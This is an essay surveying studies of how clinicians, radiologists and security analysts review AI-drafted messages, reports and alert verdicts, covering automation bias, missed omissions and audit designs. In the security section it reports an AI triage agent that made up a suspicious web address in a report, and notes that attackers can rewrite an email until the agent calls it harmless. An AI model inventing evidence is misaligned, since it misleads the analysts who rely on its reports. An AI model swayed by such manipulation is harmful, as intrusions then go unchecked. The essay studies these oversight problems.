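Many of these studies used models from 2023, and better drafts might solve most of the problems. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It compared Epic's drafts with those from two Mayo Clinic systems that searched the patient's records and then used GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the reply. Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written each draft. They judged that about 70% of the Mayo drafts needed no editing,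 compared with 28% of Epic's.

The gain was largest for completeness and empathy, which make drafts more pleasant to read, and smaller for correctness. The clinicians also agreed with each other much less about a draft's correctness, which their review is supposed to protect, than about its empathy.

Some of the errors were hard to spot. For one man with prostate cancer, all three systems recommended repeating a blood test every six months, a common schedule that was wrong for him. One Gemini draft mentioned a medicine that was not in the patient's chart. Cao and colleagues did not count errors systematically, so these examples do not show how often errors occur. They also did not measure editing time, and note that doctors may have to verify even the drafts they leave unchanged.

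Still, better drafts should reduce harm unless doctors also start using many more of them. The share of messages in which a draft's error reaches a patient is

u × e × m,

where u is the share of replies that start from a draft, e is the share of those drafts with a serious error, and m is the share of errors that the doctor misses. In Biro's simulation, m was already about two-thirds. Even if better drafts led doctors to stop checking altogether, m could rise only to 1, by a factor of 1.5. Any improvement that cut e by more than a third would then still leave fewer errors reaching patients, provided u stayed the same.

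Doctors would probably use more drafts if the drafts were better, since poor quality is part of why they avoid the current ones. If they went from using 20% of drafts to using 70% and also stopped checking them, the drafts' error rate would have to fall by more than four-fifths to keep more errors from reaching patients. This case is deliberately harsh, and it leaves out the errors in replies that doctors write by hand, some of which good drafts would prevent.

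Another proposal is to mark the parts of a draft that may be wrong. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built an automatic checker at Stanford that a hospital could use for this. It gives a language model the patient's message, the draft and up to five similar messages with the replies that clinicians sent, and asks it to identify errors. The researchers compared the checker's results on 100 messages with a physician's review. When they counted only the broad type of error, the checker found 64% of the errors and about 60% of its flags were right. Both figures were lower when it had to name the specific error.

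Even a checker this imperfect could help, under some assumptions. Suppose it flags 64 of 100 drafts with errors, and doctors correct 90% of those. If they also catch a third of the errors in the other 36, as Biro's physicians did without a checker, about 30 errors get through, compared with 67 without the checker. If they instead rely on the checker, as Meyer described, and stop checking unflagged drafts, about 42 get through, which removes about a third of the benefit.

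The assumed 90% is the weak point. Four in ten flags were false, and clinicians who have learned to dismiss repeated reminders may dismiss these too. Chen and colleagues tested whether the checker's flags matched a physician's judgment but did not test how doctors respond to them.

Highlighting doubtful words would also do little to help doctors catch the most dangerous drafts, which leave something out. In the ketoacidosis case, every sentence of a draft giving general information about stomach viruses could be accurate. The doctor needed an alert about the child's symptoms. A clinic could show that alert above the draft, or hold back the draft until the doctor has decided how urgent the message is.

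Seegmiller and colleagues suggest replacing some drafted text with "nudges" about what a reply should cover, especially where clinicians tend to disagree. For the woman with nausea, the nudge might be a note to ask about other causes, including pregnancy. The doctor would still have to write the question, so the note might save little time. But to approve a reply about her diet, the doctor would have to ignore a visible reminder, which is harder than overlooking a question nobody has raised.

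## Scans flagged, moved up the queue or reported in draft

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, normally take the next scan from a reading list, study the images and write a report for the doctor who ordered it. AI software can warn them about a suspicious scan by showing a pop-up, moving the scan up the list, marking the suspicious area on the image, or drafting a report for them to edit and sign.

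Some of the studies below compare two or three of these forms directly, but none compares a pop-up with a draft report for the same scans.

### Why a reordered list worked better than a pop-up

*Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence* (O'Neill, Xi and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways of presenting the same warning at a busy academic hospital in Dallas. From September 2017 to March 2019, commercial software checked head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. Its warnings first appeared in a pop-up on a side monitor. Later the software marked suspect scans in the reading list, and finally it moved them up the list.

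The pop-ups and marks did not shorten waiting times, even after the researchers allowed for how busy the queue was. Once the software reordered the list, flagged scans waited about 12 minutes and unflagged ones 15 to 16. The hospital introduced the three forms one after another, so other changes in the department could have affected the results. But Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes another test of pop-ups, on 9,954 head scans, that also found no gain in speed. Accuracy did not improve either, but at 99.5% it had almost no room for improvement.

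To act on a pop-up, a radiologist has to notice it, stop reading the current scan or remember the warning until they finish, then find the flagged scan and open it out of turn. If the flagged scan is only marked in the list, the radiologist still has to decide whether to skip the scans above it. If the list is reordered, the radiologist opens the top scan as usual. Like the default palliative care orders, reordering requires no extra decision from the doctor. It also carries less risk than an automatic order, because a radiologist still reads the scan before anyone treats the patient.

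Reordering the queue shortens only the wait before a scan is read, so it helps most where that wait is long. Health Imaging reports that in Dallas, waiting made up more than 90% of the turnaround time for routine scans and more than 60% for the most urgent ones. Imaging Technology News (2023) describes a later study at the same centre, in which reordering cut the average wait for scans showing a blood clot in the lungs from 33.4 to 21.4 minutes. The time spent reading them did not change, and only routine scans benefited. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* found that reordering reduced delays for inpatients and outpatients, but not significantly for emergency patients, whose scans were probably near the top of the queue already.

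Saving a few minutes in the reading queue may make little difference to the whole process. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 117,063 scans for suspected lung clots as one health system introduced AI software. The software moved suspicious scans to the top of the queue, showed an orange alert and highlighted the suspicious area on the image. For scans with clots, average time from order to diagnosis rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours. Total scan volume also grew by 16% over the period, and the researchers have not yet estimated what would have happened without the software.

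Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could not tell whether the radiologists had learned that the software was reliable or had become too willing to defer to it. On average, similar programs detect 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without one. At that accuracy, the 88% of positive findings that radiologists accepted in the second year could all be right only if more than half of all scans showed a clot, an extraordinarily high rate. So either this program was much better than average, or radiologists were accepting some false findings.

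The rate of disagreement alone doesn't show how carefully radiologists checked the alerts. Radiologists who looked at the details of about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of positive findings. Both those who seldom looked and those who looked most often agreed with only 81%. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect careful checking, and some may come from radiologists who ignored the software.

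### What reordering costs the other scans

If radiologists read at the same pace, reordering cannot reduce the total time that scans spend waiting. Any time the flagged scans gain, the others lose:

flagged scans × minutes gained = other scans × minutes lost.

Suppose that the software flags one head scan in five, roughly the share that showed bleeding in the test of pop-ups described by Radiology Business. The gap of about 3.5 minutes in Dallas would then mean that each flagged scan gained 2.8 minutes and each of the others lost 0.7 minutes. That delay to the others is acceptable if the flagged patients really are bleeding.

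Delay is more serious for a patient whose bleeding the software has missed. In a simulation of chest X-ray queues, *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (2020) found that missed cases could go to the end of the list and wait dangerously long. The researchers also tested a simple safeguard, which moves any scan to the top once it has waited for a set time.

The danger also depends on how many scans are moved up the queue. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) ran a warning system for unexpected collapsed lungs at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago, without showing its warnings to clinicians. It flagged only 78 of 97,651 X-rays, and 56 of those showed a collapsed lung. It caught 24 of the 33 urgent cases it was meant to find. Its flags were ready after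 a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists notified the treating team after 24.5 minutes. Moving the 78 X-rays to the top would have barely delayed the nine patients it missed. Software that sorts every X-ray from critical to normal could put them behind hundreds of others.

Scans are harder to rank by urgency when the list contains several kinds. Bhalla and O'Connor (2021), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, ask whether a head scan with one worrying finding should come before a chest X-ray with two. They also point out that a bleed may be larger than on yesterday's scan. A program that only detects bleeding would treat a stable bleed and a growing one alike, so the radiologist may have good reason to ignore its ranking.

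### Draft reports

The AI model at Northwestern also wrote draft reports for all kinds of plain X-rays. Huang and colleagues studied 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using these drafts in normal care between November 2023 and April 2024. They compared them with an equal number that the same radiologists had reported earlier. Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5%. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no change in speed.

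Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in accuracy or writing quality. Radiologists later corrected or added to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without. These results are reassuring, but corrections are rare and depend on somebody noticing the error. The reviewers also agreed unanimously about the accuracy of only 61% of the reports. And because the radiologists chose when to use a draft, they may have avoided drafts for difficult X-rays.

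The typical chest draft needed changes equivalent to 31% of its words, compared with 63% for other body parts, but Huang and colleagues found no evidence that drafts saved less time outside the chest. This does not fit the family doctor Burdick's guess that drafted messages save much time only if they need less than 30% editing. Perhaps radiologists can edit a report faster than doctors can edit a message because a report's structure is more predictable, with a set place for each part of the body.

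That structure may save more time than the AI does. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, had eight radiologists and medical students report the same 35 chest X-rays in three ways, at least two weeks apart:

| Form of report | Average time per X-ray | Agreement with experts (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 88 seconds | 0.58 |
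| Empty template | 37 seconds | 0.60 |
| Template filled in by AI | 25 seconds | 0.71 |

The AI's version saved 63 seconds over free text, but 51 of those came from the template alone. For the more experienced readers, the AI's extra saving was not statistically significant. However, only the AI improved accuracy, mainly among novices. The AI scored 0.81 on its own, so the readers lost some of its advantage by overruling it, as the recruiters did in Dell'Acqua's experiment.

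*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison for departments that already use templates. Three readers reported 20 chest CT scans, starting either from a standard template that described a normal patient or from a simulated AI draft. The median time was 24% shorter with drafts, falling from 573 to 435 seconds. One reader's median fell by only 25 seconds, and that reader's average time rose.

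*Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, published in 2026, also found large differences between radiologists. Drafting help cut one radiologist's writing time from 72 to 52 seconds, but another took slightly longer with it. The average for all three fell by 8%, which was not statistically significant.

Other recent tests found larger gains. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), readers reported spending 13 minutes on each CT scan when they had AI reports they could copy and edit, and 26 minutes without them. The preprint *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) describes a prospective study in which junior radiologists who started from AI drafts saved 39 of the usual 181 seconds per chest X-ray. The published version, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, reports that their work also scored higher for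 quality, averaging 4.36 instead of 4.12. A senior radiologist checked every report before release, a safeguard that many experienced radiologists work without.

At Changi General Hospital in Singapore, Sridharan, Png and colleagues combined a reordered list with drafted findings and recorded the sharpest fall in reporting time (*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, 2026). The software listed suspected findings for each chest X-ray, and the radiologist accepted or rejected each one for the report. The median reporting time for 1,054 X-rays fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. For X-rays that the software classed as normal, it fell to 12 seconds, including the time to look at the image.

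The median time from the start of a reading session to a finished report fell from 563 to 19 minutes for critical X-rays and from 672 to 64 minutes for normal ones. Reordering cannot explain the improvement for normal X-rays, because the software put those last. Faster reporting can explain only part of it, since reporting became about four times faster but the wait before it became 16 times shorter. The two sessions probably differed in other ways. Radiologists worked through live lists in the first session and a saved set of the same X-rays in the second. The difference between critical and normal X-rays within the second session (19 versus 64 minutes) is better evidence of the effect of reordering.

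These gains would be worth little if radiologists missed more findings. Sridharan and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they recorded what the radiologists changed. The radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings in 47% of cases and added one it had not listed in only 3%. This could mean that the software suggested too many findings and missed few, or that the radiologists checked the listed findings and did not look hard for others.

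### When the software is wrong

A wrong suggestion can mislead even very experienced radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious each of 50 mammograms was. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

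Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These figures do not show how many mistakes the radiologists would have made without any suggestion. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, which is artificially high. In practice, radiologists would see fewer wrong suggestions but might be less prepared for them.

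Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI result in one session. In the other three they saw a supposed AI result of "normal" or "abnormal", which was wrong for the same 12 X-rays each time. The researchers varied whether the radiologists believed the result would stay on the patient's record, and whether a box marked the suspicious area.

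| What the radiologists saw | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | Needless follow-up when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Verdict kept on record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Verdict deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Verdict kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists ordered fewer needless scans when they thought the AI's result would be deleted. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that contradicting the AI feels legally riskier when its result stays on record. Hospitals that keep the original AI draft beside the signed report might create the same pressure, but they may need that draft to investigate mistakes.

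Radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, even though no box appeared on the X-rays that the AI had wrongly called normal. The researchers think boxes on other X-rays may have saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. Practice may also explain the result, because the session with boxes always came last. The figures for missed cancers are based on only four X-rays and five radiologists, so a few decisions could change them a lot.

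A study published in July 2026 used a commercial tool and found a similar effect when the software did not mark a cancer. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of these unmarked cancers that readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer and shorter pauses on the images. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the AI had not highlighted the right area.

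Yet false marks did not lead these readers to raise more false alarms. On healthy mammograms that the AI had marked, they gave the correct all-clear 39% of the time, up from 21% without AI. One likely reason is that each mark came with a score. In one example, two marks had scores of 35 out of 100 and another had 10, and the number of readers who wrongly suspected cancer fell from six to two. A low score can reassure a reader, but the label "abnormal" in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues could not. Experience also helps with false marks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that false marks reduced how often inexperienced readers called a brain scan unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but had no effect on very experienced readers.

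An AI system's missed findings are harder for radiologists to check than its false marks, because there is no mark to inspect. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* covered 18,680 chest X-rays in routine care. AI cut the average reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when it found nothing, but saved no time when it found something. Much of the benefit of AI may therefore come from the cases where a missed finding is hardest to notice.

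A wrong draft could be more dangerous than no output, since it can state in full sentences that the lungs are clear when they aren't. Researchers have tested wrong drafts much less than wrong marks. Acosta and colleagues planted one to three errors in half of their simulated drafts. The readers' final reports contained about eight clinically significant errors in 30 reports with drafts and 11 in 29 without. This looks much better than the result for drafted messages, where physicians missed two-thirds of the planted errors, perhaps because radiologists have the scan in front of them and are used to checking trainees' reports. But only about 15 of the reports started from a faulty draft. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the text, which helps readers check for false findings more than for missing ones.

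An AI draft can be nearly as good as a radiologist's report and still have many omissions for the radiologist to find. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which evaluators judged that 18.5% of AI reports missed something, compared with 17.8% of radiologists' reports. A radiologist and an AI system with the same miss rate can still do better together than either would alone, provided they miss different things and the radiologist looks at the whole image.

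### Looking before or after the AI

One way to keep the radiologist's view independent is to show the AI's findings only after the radiologist has read the scan. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls an AI used this way a "second reader". A "concurrent reader" shows its findings while the radiologist is reading the scan, as most draft reports do.

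Concurrent reading, in which radiologists see the AI's results from the start, is usually faster than reading the scan first. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a review of studies on lung nodules, found that AI shortened reading time when used concurrently and lengthened it when radiologists saw its results afterwards. In the two studies that compared the approaches, radiologists detected a share of nodules about two percentage points higher when they read the scan first.

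In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's results immediately, and others saw them after recording their own answers. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers. They took no longer than the others. The AI was more accurate than the participants, so seeing its results first gave slightly better results overall, although it led people to accept more of the AI's mistakes. The order made little difference for life-threatening findings.

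Answering before seeing the AI's results therefore prevents some errors, but people may then reject correct advice. Suppose an AI detects 900 of 1,000 cancers, and radiologists on their own would miss 180 of those 900. If they see the AI's results first, assume they accept all 900 correct findings but miss 61 of the other 100, the rate in the 2026 mammography study. If they read the scans first, they miss only 29 of those 100, but they also have to change their minds about the 180. Reading the scans first leads to fewer missed cancers only if they accept the AI's correction in more than about 148 of the 180 cases, or 82%. The veterinary radiologists' reluctance to revise their answers suggests this may be hard to achieve.

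Radiologists also need to revise a rating because of what the image shows, not only because they trust the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees rated mammograms and then saw the AI's assessment. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say the AI had shown them something they had overlooked as to say they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, they mostly cited trust. A box around the finding would let a radiologist check the AI's correction against the image before accepting it.

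In the veterinary experiment, people selected findings on a screen rather than writing reports. A radiologist who had to write a full report before seeing the draft would lose the time the draft was meant to save. Recording only the main answer first, such as "clot" or "no clot", would be quicker. If that took ten seconds, it would take up about a third of the time that drafts saved at Northwestern.

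## Security analysts given alerts or finished verdicts

Security operations centres are teams that watch an organisation's computers for intrusions. Detection tools send them alerts about events such as a login from an unusual country. For each alert, an analyst gathers context from several other tools, judges whether the activity is harmless or malicious, and closes the alert or escalates it to a senior colleague. If the analyst closes an alert about a real intrusion, the mistake may go unnoticed because the affected computer can keep working normally.

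AI agents can now investigate an alert first and give the analyst a written verdict with a recommended action, which turns the alert into a draft. Most alerts are harmless, so the analyst is usually approving a recommendation to do nothing.

Only one of the studies below included deliberately wrong verdicts and compared analysts who saw them with analysts who did not. The others each examined a single form of help or relied on practitioners' accounts of their work.

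### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres, before language models were used for this kind of work. The title comes from one analyst's estimate of how many alarms were false. But analysts used "false positive" both for false alarms, where the tool reports something that did not happen, and for "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data.

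A more accurate detector would remove false alarms but not benign triggers. An analyst has to know the organisation to recognise those, and AI systems often lack that knowledge. A manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) said that a language model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night.

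People sometimes fail to act on plain alerts, too. In 2013, attackers installed malware at the US retailer Target to steal customers' card details. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a detection tool caught the malware and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware itself, but Target's staff had switched that feature off.

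### Approving a decision not to act

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI agent for a university's security centre, with funding from the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. The agent checks an outside address against reputation services, searches the logs for the machine that contacted it, identifies the machine's owner and drafts a report. Six analysts chose to use it on 108 alerts between April and July 2026. They reused at least part of its text in 98 reports but agreed with its verdict in only 72. Their published counts imply the following decisions:

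| Agent's verdict | Analyst: harmless | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

In 34 of the 36 disagreements, analysts moved the alert towards harmless. Local knowledge explains many of these changes. Fifteen of the uncertain alerts that analysts closed as harmless came from a single rule about "tunnels", which make a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often set these up.

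The first row is harder to interpret. The agent may have been right all 38 times, especially since analysts chose which alerts to give it, or analysts may have stopped looking once they read "harmless". Nobody re-investigated the closed alerts, so the study doesn't show which happened.

Analysts may miss a wrong "harmless" verdict for several reasons, including the effort of correcting it. In an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra work. An analyst who overrules a "harmless" verdict has to start an investigation, but can often just close the alert after overruling a "malicious" one.

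Analysts, like radiologists, also find omissions harder to spot than false findings. In one of the university's reports, the agent had made up a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this by asking where it came from. If the agent had instead overlooked a real address, the analyst would have had no reason to ask about it.

If an analyst approves a wrong recommendation to lock an employee's account, the employee will probably call the help desk within the hour. But nobody calls when an analyst wrongly closes an alert about a stolen password, so the intruder keeps reading the employee's email.

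Analysts can misjudge the AI's accuracy if they learn about its false alarms but not about most of the attacks it missed. Suppose it gives 900 "harmless" verdicts, nine of them wrong, and 100 "malicious" verdicts, 20 of them wrong. The analysts soon hear about all 20 false alarms but discover only one of the nine missed attacks. They will think "harmless" verdicts are wrong about once in 900 times, when the true rate is one in 100.

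### Planted wrong verdicts

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how analysts respond to both kinds of error. Microsoft, which makes the agent, employs Bono and ran the study. In it, 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group had no AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it judged malicious first. A third group had the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI was involved.

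The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono changed two verdicts in each set of 25, marking one attack as harmless and one harmless email as malicious. Analysts who saw the verdicts knew that about 95% of "harmless" verdicts and 80% of "malicious" ones were right.

| Email and verdict | Outcome | With verdicts | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, marked malicious | Analyst catches it | 88% | 82% |
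| Harmless, marked harmless | Analyst clears it | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, marked malicious | Analyst raises a false alarm | 54% | 48% |
| Attack, marked harmless | Analyst misses it | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows were statistically significant. Analysts who saw the verdicts spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the group without AI, and were not significantly more likely to accept a wrong "malicious" verdict. But they missed far more of the attacks that the agent had marked harmless.

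The order of the emails may explain part of that gap. Analysts with verdicts always saw the wrongly cleared attack among the last 20 emails, when they may have been tired or expecting nothing dangerous. The group without AI could see it at any point in the sequence. The third group could help separate the effects of order and verdict, but Bono does not report its results on these emails.

The verdicts also reduced false alarms by 21 points, or about four across the 19 correctly cleared emails in each set. They raised the risk of missing the wrongly cleared attack by 29 points. Counting only the significant differences, the analysts avoided about 14 false alarms for each additional attack they missed. If its agent made errors at the same rate, a security centre that considers a missed attack more than 14 times as bad as a false alarm would be better off without the verdicts.

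### Closing alerts that nobody reads

Microsoft's product goes further than the experiment by closing the emails it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst, so these verdicts are no longer drafts. Bono argues that little is lost, since analysts tend to agree with the "harmless" verdicts.

The experiment's own figures suggest that review is worth more than that. Even after seeing the wrong verdict, analysts caught 54% of the attacks marked harmless. Suppose that the agent misses one attack in five, as in the experiment. If it closes the "harmless" emails unseen, analysts can catch only

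0.8 × 88% ≈ 70%

of all attacks. If they also review the "harmless" emails, they catch another 0.2 × 54%, or 11%, for a total of 81%. The group without AI caught 79%. Bono reports that the difference between 70% and 79% was not statistically significant after adjusting for experience, so the product may not be worse than unaided analysts. But reviewing everything would catch more attacks than closing most of the emails unseen.

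Reading every email would also take much longer. Analysts who saw the verdicts took about 50 minutes to judge all 25 emails, not significantly less than the 57 minutes taken without AI. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they only make sense as minutes.) When Bono counted only the time spent on emails marked malicious, analysts found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. With a less accurate agent and more attacks among the emails, they found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, 83% of the gain came from not reading the "harmless" emails, and the rest from the verdicts and explanations.

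Microsoft (2026) says the phishing agent saves analysts at one US hospital network more than 200 hours a month. The company also cites "independent" randomised studies of the agent, giving the same 77% improvement in accuracy that its own employee reported. The 77% refers to a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are right, and most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

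### Speed and accuracy in earlier studies

Microsoft had previously tested a more general security assistant, which summarised incidents, explained attackers' scripts and suggested responses. The company's researchers randomly gave it to half of 147 professionals and half of 149 novices (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*). With the assistant, professionals scored 7% higher on multiple-choice questions and novices 35% higher. At equal accuracy, professionals were 23% faster and novices 26% faster. Professionals were slower at one task, choosing a response, possibly because the assistant often took more than 20 seconds to open.

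Novices estimated that the assistant had saved them 38 minutes, but the group without it took only five minutes longer, partly because many in that group gave up. Professionals' summaries contained 49% more of the key facts with the assistant, but the language model that graded them did not check for invented ones. Both test incidents were attacks, so the experiment could not show whether the assistant led people to close real attacks as harmless.

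*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that recommends a verdict on an incident, classifying it as an attack, a false alarm or a true but harmless alert. The system's average precision in the company's tests was 87%, but Microsoft did not measure whether analysts worked faster. To keep its recommendations about 90% accurate, the deployed system offers them for only 41% of incidents.

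The paper reports that the system rarely mistook an attack for something harmless, at a rate of 2.4%. That is a share of all incidents in the test, most of which were not attacks. Of the 1,149 actual attacks, the system classified 220 (19%) as harmless. The deployed system withholds its less confident verdicts, so its rate should be lower.

These figures also depend on customers' analysts being right, because Microsoft used their decisions both to train the system and to test it. If analysts approve a wrong "harmless" verdict, the next version can be trained on that mistake. The first Epic sepsis model had a similar weakness, since it learned from what doctors did. Microsoft reports that 89% of customers' responses to the recommendations were positive, but a response confirming a wrong verdict would also have counted as positive.

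### Evidence with or without a verdict

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an AI system normally give analysts the evidence it has gathered and leave the verdict to them. The study, supported by the security company eSentire and Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, examined 3,090 questions that 45 eSentire analysts asked GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The analysts mostly wanted explanations of computer commands or help with writing, and they asked whether something was malicious in only 4% of the questions.

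Singh and colleagues interpret this as a preference for making their own decisions. But the analysts may have avoided asking GPT-4 for verdicts because it could not investigate. It had no access to the company's systems, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. The study did not measure speed or accuracy, so it can't show which kind of help worked better.

Analysts at the university wanted evidence before they would use the verdicts. They tried the agent on only three alerts in its first four weeks. After Banstola and colleagues added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, analysts used it on another 105. The three most frequent users estimated it saved them 30% to 50% of their time, but the study had no timed comparison and did not test accuracy.

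Evidence such as screenshots is more useful for checking "malicious" verdicts than "harmless" ones. A screenshot can prove that the agent consulted a page, but not that it consulted all the right ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. One clear sign of an attack can confirm a "malicious" verdict, but to confirm a "harmless" one the analyst has to rule out the other possibilities, which may take as long as the original investigation.

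Still, analysts without AI are not especially reliable or easy to audit. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of a security centre judged real alarms and explained their decisions. 83% of the decisions were correct, but few came with a correct justification. An AI agent can run the same searches on every alert and leave a record of them. One analyst at the university said the agent took over "boring procedural tasks" and left time for deeper analysis.

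The same analyst later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Analysts who rely on an agent this much may learn less, like the chess students who could ask for the best move. The 25 practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried less about false alarms than about missing attacks by relying too much on AI, and most preferred AI to assist with triage rather than automate it. They also warned that attackers could manipulate the language model. An attacker can keep rewriting an email until the agent calls it harmless, whereas a disease does not change its symptoms to get past a hospital's software.

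### Re-investigating closed alerts

A security centre can look for missed attacks by re-investigating a random sample of the alerts it has closed. Banstola and colleagues suggest having independent analysts redo some of theirs. The difficulty is that missed attacks are rare. Suppose an AI system closes 10,000 alerts a month, 20 of which are real attacks. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is

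0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

Even if careful reviewers find no attacks in the sample, the centre can only be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the closures were wrong, which still allows for almost 100 missed attacks.

The reviewers should not see the original verdict. In Bono's experiment, analysts caught 83% of the wrongly cleared attacks without the verdict, but only 54% with it. But analysts without the verdict also called 35% of the correctly cleared emails malicious. In a sample of 300, that would mean about 105 false alarms for more experienced staff to resolve. At the experiment's pace of 2.4 minutes per harmless email, the first review alone would take about 12 hours.

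Planting known attacks with "harmless" verdicts, as Bono did, is an easier way to test whether analysts are paying attention. With 100 planted attacks, a centre could estimate its analysts' detection rate far better than from the one or two real attacks in a random sample. But planted attacks can't be used to measure how often the AI itself labels real attacks harmless, and they resemble only attacks the centre already knows about. A centre therefore needs the random sample as well, perhaps with extra checks on alerts about administrators' accounts, where a missed attack could do the most damage.

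After confirming an attack, a centre could also search for similar alerts that it had closed as harmless and reopen them. The system described by Freitas and Gharib searches the past 180 days for incidents similar to a new one, and Microsoft's experts judged 94% of its suggestions relevant. Such a search could find missed attacks that a random sample would probably not include, but only once somebody has noticed the first one.

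## Software warnings sent as notices or as ready-made fixes

Security analysts look for attackers who may already have broken in. Software developers get earlier warnings about vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to break in. Many of these flaws are in code the developers did not write. A program may rely on ten to several thousand packages made by other people, called its dependencies. When somebody fixes a flaw in a package, every program that uses the package has to update to the new version.

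Developers can receive a software warning as an alert or as a draft. The draft is a pull request, a proposed code change that a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) can read and merge with a click. The old version stays unless someone merges the change.

Researchers have compared software projects that used alerts with projects that used drafted fixes for the same problem. Such comparisons are rare outside a laboratory. But this one was not randomised, and the drafts came from simple rule-based bots, years before AI systems wrote fixes.

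### Badges and pull requests

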